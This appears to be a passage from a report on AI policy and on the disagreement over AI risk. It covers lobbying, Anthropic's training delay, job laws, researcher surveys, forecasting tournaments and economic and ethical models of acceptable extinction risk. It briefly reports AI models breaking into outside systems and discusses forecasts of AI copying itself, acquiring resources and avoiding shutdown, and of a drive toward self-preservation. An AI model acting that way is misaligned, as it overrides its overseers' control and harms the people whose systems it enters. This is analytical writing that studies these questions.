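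In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict state rules. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole wants heavy regulation, and fits somewhat better with Jensen Huang's suspicion that companies want fewer legal obligations.

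Anthropic is a partial exception. It has supported disclosure laws that other companies resisted, but these laws mostly require what Anthropic already did voluntarily. They also exempt smaller companies from the most expensive duties, so they do little to keep out start-ups. Ng could still be right about a future licensing law, since a company might oppose strict rules today and welcome them once it has a lead to protect.

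### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities. No current law requires either commitment.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive at all, while the six weeks is the delay to one step in making one company's next model.

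During the delay, Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and can use any better methods it finds when the big training run starts. Kaplan says most of the recent growth in what models can do has come from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Other companies are also continuing their work.

A six-week pause in Anthropic's large pretraining runs could delay frontier AI progress by roughly a few days. Suppose, using illustrative fractions that don't come from the AI Futures Project, that these runs account for a quarter of Anthropic's progress and Anthropic accounts for a quarter of progress at the frontier. The delay would then be 42 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 2.6 days. If every frontier company paused for six weeks, the delay would be about ten days on the same assumptions.

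The estimate is good evidence that one company can't slow AI much by delaying a single training run. The delay could still be useful, because the extra weeks could let Anthropic fix a security flaw before it trains a more capable model. Outsiders would need to know what the company fixed to judge whether the delay helped.

### Laws about jobs

Governments have done much less about job loss. A 1988 US law, the WARN Act, requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but not to say whether AI caused it. In March 2025 New York added a question about automation to its notice form. No employer answered yes in the first few months, although companies around the country were telling investors that AI was making staff unnecessary. Either AI caused few of New York's layoffs or employers were unwilling to report it.

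In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. Such reports would be more useful than press releases if officials could check them, but they would miss slower hiring, which accounts for most of the effects on jobs found so far.

Employment laws on AI are mainly about fairness. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and the EU's postponed rules will cover hiring and the management of workers. These laws may protect applicants from biased programs, but they don't help people whose occupations disappear.

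Retraining has fared worse. In its July 2025 AI plan, the White House told the Labor Department to study AI's effects on work and to use existing money for rapid retraining. But the main federal programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, which would be an obvious model, stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

Cost probably explains part of the difference. A disclosure law applies to a handful of rich companies and costs taxpayers very little. The retraining programme in Karger and colleagues' survey would cost up to $50 billion for a million workers. Governments have acted first on the risk researchers disagree about most, while retraining, which most of the surveyed economists support, remains largely unfunded.

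### Evidence that the rules work

There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules has slowed AI development. Amodei says progress sped up drastically from about the summer of 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for half a year. SB 53 makes companies publish safety plans, which was unlikely to slow them down, so the speedup doesn't show that the law failed. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but that delayed Europeans' access to the models, not the development of the models.

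There is also little evidence of reduced harm. Published plans let outsiders check a company's behaviour against its own commitments, but an accusation that a company broke them doesn't prove that anyone became safer. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its plan required. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune.

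Enforcement is only beginning in New York, where the attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California must start publishing anonymous yearly summaries of incident reports in 2027, followed by New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. These summaries will be hard to interpret. If California reports no incidents for 2026, that could mean the companies were careful, or that the break-ins that summer fell outside the legal definition of an incident.

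## What surveys and forecasting studies reveal about the disagreement

People who dismiss the extinction warnings and people who agree with them can each cite a large survey of AI researchers. In one, about 3% of the answers named existential risk as the greatest worry. In the other, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something about as bad. These results can both be right because the researchers were answering very different questions.

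### A greatest worry and a probability

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a University College London (UCL) survey from the summer of 2024. They asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories by hand. Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse and misinformation. Jobs came fourth with 7.1%, and existential risk accounted for 3.4%.

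Alignment and control, a separate category, accounted for 4.0% of answers, and human disempowerment for another 1.0%. Because an answer could belong to as many as three categories, these two and existential risk together cover at most 8.4% of answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". That figure understates concern about losing control of AI, though even 8.4% is a small minority.

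AI Impacts, a research organisation that focuses on existential risk, asked for probabilities instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Everyone who finished the survey answered the last question in this table and one of the other three, assigned at random.

| What researchers gave a probability for | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
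|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes such an outcome | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes such an outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run result is extremely bad, for example extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 5% | 38% |

A researcher who thinks AI is almost certain to spread misinformation and has a 10% chance of causing extinction might name misinformation in the UCL survey and still belong to the large minority in the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts' results are consistent with this. When it asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years, false information ranked highest, with 86% of researchers saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

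These answers are still odd, because someone who firmly believed in a 10% chance of extinction would probably worry about it more than about fake videos. Some researchers may think the danger is far off, since only one of the four questions set a time limit. Others may have given a number that has little influence on what they worry about.

The AI Impacts survey alone could also support opposite headlines. In it, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, but 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

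### How much the numbers mean

Researchers gave a higher median probability to extinction caused by losing control of AI than to extinction caused by AI in any way. The first can't be more likely, because the second includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but answers like these are rough impressions.

Their dates are also inconsistent. On average, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every occupation the date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 69-year difference as an example of how wording affects surveys.

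Other researchers found an even larger effect when they gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for the probability of extinction in the same form. The answers were almost a million times lower than with the usual wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that only one study has found this, and that a person who means 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5. That is a reasonable defence of the 5% median, but it doesn't show which wording measures people's beliefs more accurately.

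Critics also suspect that worried people were more likely to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions promote the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts answers that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that it paid people to take part so that uninterested researchers would reply too. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it is also a reason not to treat 5% as an expert judgement.

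About 5% of the people invited to take the UCL survey finished it, compared with 14% for AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for the UCL survey, but that includes people who started and didn't finish. We can't tell from either survey what the large majority who didn't reply think.

Who answers a survey can affect the results even more than how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the first question in the table before the event began. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, but these people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk, so they were obviously not typical.

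Both surveys are now out of date. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in June 2026 its website still listed the results as "coming soon". The UCL paper appeared in 2026 but uses answers from 2024, before AI agents had broken into outside companies or helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think researchers should be concerned about it.

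Field found that certain beliefs tended to go together. People who saw AI as a controllable tool expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always switch them off, and wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and put more weight on safety research. Some prominent researchers fit neither description. Yann LeCun, for example, wants to build machines that pursue objectives but is confident that engineers can control them.

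The people who saw AI as a tool also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field also asked about scalable oversight, or methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

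Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry may explain their knowledge. Astrologers know more astrological terms than astronomers do and are much more likely to believe in astrology, but that isn't evidence that astrology works. A sceptic could also argue that some worry comes from not knowing enough about ordinary machine learning, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about it.

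Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field estimates that 10% of the people he contacted replied, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to reply. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that supported his study. His percentages are therefore a poor guide to the views of the whole field.

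Field also tried to change people's minds by randomly giving each person one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, and a five-minute reading is a weak test of persuasion.

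### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding test in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Of the 22 participants, 11 were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and 11 were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of the worried group. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided AI researchers are.

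Over eight weeks the participants read each other's reasoning, argued online and met in pairs by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast whether, by 2100, AI would cause human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than most definitions of existential catastrophe, because it leaves out a future in which billions of people live permanently under AI rule.

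The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise most of the other's arguments well. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement did notice that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's argument that humanity's survival also depends on many things going right. Still, the study is stronger evidence than Field's correlation on whether ignorance causes scepticism, because these sceptics learned the arguments in detail and remained sceptical.

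People in other fields also find it hard to change their minds in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The journal version of the AI study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

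### What could change their minds by 2030

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 cruxes, mostly questions that events would answer by 2030 and that might change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

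Part of the reason is mathematical. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of believing 1% accounts for the whole 0.1%. The 5% figure is an average over all possible answers, including unsurprising ones, so a surprising discovery could still change the sceptic's mind a great deal.

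Strong evidence can widen the gap. Suppose both groups see evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. A person who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% should raise it to about 1.2%, and a person who had put it at 20% should raise it to about 71%. Both have interpreted the evidence correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

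The events of 2025 and 2026 already bear on several of the cruxes, though most won't have final answers until 2030.

| Kind of evidence | Whose forecasts it would change most | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Both groups | Models have broken into outside systems, which alone would not meet the test |
| Harmful power-seeking by AI | Sceptics | Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four break-ins |
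| New lethal technologies | Sceptics | Models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help in a laboratory trial, which did not test newer models |
| Progress on alignment | Worried group | Anthropic's head of alignment science says it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence |
| Near-term economic effects and many AI abilities | Neither group much | AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and hiring of young workers has weakened in exposed occupations |

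The break-ins are the most relevant evidence here, because the sceptics had said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. They should probably raise their forecasts somewhat. But the crux requires more than a successful attack, and its wording is ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong asked whether an AI would have to get into secured computing clusters and run across them, or only start new copies when someone shut one down, which would be far easier.

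A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be more impressive, but the participants did not expect progress in most AI abilities to change their views much. They did expect to learn a lot if people on their own side changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would mean surprising new evidence had appeared. It could also mean that people follow their friends, in which case a whole group could change its views without learning anything new.

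### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were much closer on some other questions. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or irrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
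| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics were as confident as the worried group that AI would surpass people at most mental work this century, but the two groups disagreed about what would happen next. Economists similarly disagree more about how AI would affect jobs than about how fast it will advance. Some sceptics thought AI would also need great physical abilities to do severe harm, and that many tasks would still require people.

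Several sceptics shared Gary Marcus's doubt that even a hostile superintelligence could kill everybody. That doubt is unlikely to be the whole disagreement, because the second row shows that the groups were still 31 points apart about a disaster that killed most people.

There is more reason for caution about the 30% and 40% figures. The thousand-year question counted outcomes that the main question left out, such as a halving of the population or average well-being below 4 out of 10, so the forecasts can't show how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the milder outcomes. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over a thousand years, and most research on forecasting skill covers two years or less.

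The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The groups differ most over how soon they expect AI to take over the main role in the world. A government that accepted the sceptics' forecast would expect to have four centuries to prepare.

### Theory and precedent

Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in outlook that is not specific to AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried participants gave such reasoning more weight and started from the precedent that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

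What happened to mammoths when they met humans and the slow progress of most technologies are both real precedents, and it isn't obvious which one fits AI better. People design AI and can test it before release, which mammoths could not do with humans. But the slow progress of most technologies is weak evidence about a technology that might improve itself.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether the worried group really does generally prefer theory. One suggested that anyone predicting an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. Another agreed but replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He added that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. That is a serious point, but its strength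 depends on whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to a question about 2100.

### Who was better at forecasting AI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025.

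Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

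On the Olympiad alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should afterwards put about 79% of their trust in the experts, since 8.6/(8.6 + 2.3) is 0.79. But that is trust in their view of how fast AI improves. It doesn't show that they are also right about extinction, because they could predict AI progress well without knowing whether very capable AI would turn against people. The four results are also closely related, because one unexpected advance in language models could raise all of them together.

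Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, partly because both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the long run.

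This finding counts against the claim that the best forecasters have settled the question in either direction. But it's a weak test of judgement about AI, because the accuracy scores also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. Someone who understood AI well could have lost points on the climate questions. A score based only on AI questions would be more relevant, though four closely related results would be too few to rely on.

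Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI in some areas. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on a later panel expected the best AI to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to suspect that the institute's 2026 panel, which gave median dates around 2050 for AI that outperforms strong professionals, is also too cautious. But according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters' predictions for 2025 were about right on average for test scores, too low for revenue and too high for public attention.

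More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

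## How values change the answer when the facts are agreed

Better forecasts would not end every argument about AI. Two people could agree that a new model has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and one might accept that risk in exchange for a cure for cancer while the other found it outrageous. A simple test for a value dispute is to ask whether the people arguing would still want different things if they agreed on every probability and every effect.

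The philosopher Charles Stevenson illustrates this with a pay dispute in *Facts and Values* (1963). A union and a company may disagree in belief, for example about how much the cost of living has risen. They also disagree in attitude, because the union wants higher wages and the company doesn't. Agreeing on the facts may change their attitudes, but two people could share all their beliefs and still want opposite things. The dispute can also end while they still disagree about the facts, because the union has no reason to keep arguing about the cost of living if the company agrees to raise wages. Similarly, people who disagree completely about the risk of extinction can still support the same containment standards for AI experiments.

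Stevenson thought people usually can't tell at the start of an argument whether agreement on the facts would end it. The economist Milton Friedman (1966) was more optimistic, arguing in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that disinterested citizens in Western countries disagreed about economic policy mostly because they predicted different results. Supporters and opponents of a minimum wage, for instance, both want poor workers to earn a living wage, but they disagree about whether the law would raise their pay or put them out of work.

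### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out how long people should run an AI that makes them much richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, the AI raises each person's yearly consumption at a rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk d. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). The best T is the one that gives the highest expected well-being:

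expected well-being = e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from a year of life with consumption c. Death counts as zero.

Running the AI for another year raises consumption by about g × c. Each extra dollar adds u′(c) to well-being, so the benefit is g × c × u′(c). The cost is a chance d of losing u(c). People should therefore continue as long as d × u(c) is less than g × c × u′(c), which rearranges to:

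u(c) / (c × u′(c)) < g/d

Dividing by u′(c) converts well-being into dollars, so the left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of annual consumption. People should stop when a year of life is worth g/d times annual consumption.

Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. If g is 10% and d is 1%, then g/d is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The speed of this increase depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

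If relative risk aversion is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. A year of life is then worth (6 + ln(c/c₀)) times consumption. This multiple reaches 10 when ln(c/c₀) is 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

If relative risk aversion is 2, a year of life is worth 7c/c₀ − 1 times consumption. This reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4.4% risk. Both results match the figures that Jones reports:

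| Yearly extinction risk | Relative risk aversion | Final consumption, compared with today | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | No change | 0 | 0% |

Two people who agree on the growth and the yearly risk could therefore disagree on how much risk to accept, with one accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other only about 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2%, g/d (growth divided by yearly risk) is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so everyone in the table should stop at once. In this example, differences in risk aversion matter only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. Jones says his two risk figures are "completely made up", so the model can't show which policy is right.

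Risk aversion is partly an empirical question, because economists can estimate it from how people invest and buy insurance. But it is a value question whether a government should gamble with everyone's lives the way people gamble with their savings.

People can also want different policies because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose the yearly risk is 2% and everyone has a relative risk aversion of 2. The average American should want to stop the AI immediately, but a person with half as much to spend should want it to run for about five years.

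### If AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year. For a relative risk aversion of 2, his assumptions give a total well-being of 325 units without AI and about 342 with it. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − risk) × 342 is more than 325, so people should accept a risk of up to 4.9%.

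If AI also halves the death rate, total well-being with AI rises to 458 units, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference in this model because money has a limited effect on well-being. With a relative risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption would raise the well-being of a year of life only from 6 to 7, while extra years of life have no such limit. For cautious people, the factual question of whether AI would lengthen lives therefore matters far more in this model than how rich AI would make them.

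The table also suggests that values decide the matter when the risk is intermediate. Everyone in it should go ahead if the risk is Andrew Ng's one in 10 million, and refuse if disaster is almost certain, as Eliezer Yudkowsky believes. At Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20%, someone with nearly logarithmic utility would accept the risk for the sake of growth alone, while the others would accept it only if AI also lengthened lives. Differences in forecasts can matter just as much. Two people with the same values, including a relative risk aversion of 2, would make opposite decisions about an AI that only speeds up growth if one accepted the adversarial collaboration's median forecast of 20% and the other its median forecast of 0.12%.

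Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, although he acknowledges that many people see these very differently.

### People who have not been born

Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from existing. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) shows how much counting those generations can change a calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Nick Bostrom once estimated that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If they count equally, the same risk is an expected loss of 10 billion lives.

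Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never existing will reject the second figure even if they accept all the facts, including the probability and the estimate of future population. Häggström is sympathetic to counting future people, but he considers it an impractical detour in arguments about AI because he thinks people alive today are in danger too.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. After allowing for how well safety spending might work, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. The exceptions mostly combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. The exact percentage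 is very uncertain because nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes, but people who disagree about how much future generations matter can still support a large budget.

Concern for future generations matters more to the decision whether to build the AI at all, and it doesn't always favour caution. Jones considered an AI that makes consumption infinite at once, again with a relative risk aversion of 2. Giving the future more weight lowered the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, but raised it from 30% to 91% if the AI also halved the death rate. With fewer deaths and the same birth rate, the population grows faster forever, and the result depends mostly on those extra people. Anyone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself can reject that result.

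### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people alive now, deliberately leaving out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and in his view building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately instead of never would then raise life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

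People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait is then about nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of work would lower it by about two percentage points, just enough to make up for the people who would die during that year.

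These calculations give the thousandth year of life the same weight as the next one. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Allowing for this lengthens the best delays, but not radically.

His conclusion, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn much more once they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

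In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, which were central to his own earlier work, and assumes that people care mainly about how long and how well they themselves will live. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The two want very different things even though they agree about many of the facts. Häggström agrees that an aligned superintelligence would have an excellent chance of extending lives, and Bostrom accepts that the risk could be large.

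In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. That is a fair reason to do the calculation, but it also makes the 97% figure a poor guide for governments.

### Who has to prove what

Regulators can err by allowing a dangerous AI model or by blocking a safe one. Someone who thinks the first mistake is 99 times as bad as the second should block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Someone who thinks it is only nine times as bad should block a model only when that chance is above 10%. These two people would disagree about whether to block a model that both consider 5% likely to be dangerous.

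Häggström, like supporters of licensing, puts the burden of proof on developers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. The true chance could be higher, because a harmless release may be evidence that similar models are safe.

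Whether a company bears the burden of proof matters because people often have to decide without knowing the probabilities. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, and the test went ahead, but a report published the next year still called further work "highly desirable". Someone who accepts the physicists' estimate could still think they should have finished that work before the test.

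### Who may impose the risk

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump over an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse. The driver at least asks for their consent, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thinks they are risking.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same problem. A heart patient decides whether to risk their own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's.

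A government can't ask everyone to consent to every technology the way a doctor asks a patient to consent to treatment. If each person had a veto, almost nothing could go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto isn't really informed consent, because some people can't opt out. Häggström therefore wants democratic consent, through elections in which voters are well informed about AI and the parties treat it as a major issue. In his criticism of Bostrom, he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

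Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that people impose risks on others all the time, for instance by driving to work. He is right that imposing a small risk without consent isn't always wrong. But drivers impose similar risks on one another, most people benefit from roads, and an insurer can compensate a victim's family. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Someone could agree that driving and developing AI carry the same probability of death and still think only driving is fair.

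A ban also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as those who would die waiting for a cure. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore have a reason to move faster. Whatever the forecasts show, others will think it is much worse to kill a healthy person than to fail to save a sick one.

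### Lost jobs and the worth of work

Risk aversion also affects how people weigh a large loss for a few against small gains for many. Imagine 100 workers who each earn $50,000. AI raises the income of 99 of them by $1,000 each, while the other loses a job and their income falls to $10,000. Total income rises by $59,000.

If utility is logarithmic, meaning relative risk aversion is 1, the 99 small gains add up to 1.96 units of well-being and the one loss is 1.61 units, so the change is good overall. If relative risk aversion is 2, the gains add up to 1.94 units and the loss is 4 units, so the change is bad. In Jones's model, the same difference in risk aversion determines whether a large risk of extinction is worth accepting.

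The winners could avoid the problem by each paying the person who lost the job about $404. Everyone would then have at least as much money as before. Whether governments would arrange this is a question of fact. Someone might still object that it is wrong to take away a person's career and offer money in return.

Work also gives many people a purpose, status and company. Suppose researchers found that people on a generous basic income were no lonelier or less happy than workers. One person might conclude that nothing important had been lost, while another might still think a good life involves being useful to others. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* argues that life could remain meaningful without work. Häggström suspects that most readers will find the book's scenarios unpleasant.

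The public supports a job guarantee much more strongly than economists do. This could be because the public values work more highly, or because the two groups expect the policy to have different effects. Häggström says that transforming the labour market without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice, even if AI causes no catastrophe.

### Five disputes

The table applies the test to some of the main disputes about AI.

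| Dispute | Would it survive agreement on the facts? | What people could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of extinction | No | How much risk is acceptable |
| Job forecasts | No | How bad the losses would be, and who should pay for them |
| Basic income | Partly | Whether people who can work should have to |
| Rules on AI research | Partly, but it would shrink a lot | Freedom of research, and whether it is worse to allow a danger or block something useful |
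| A pause | Often, if the risk is moderate | Risk aversion, future generations, the claims of people who are ill, and consent |

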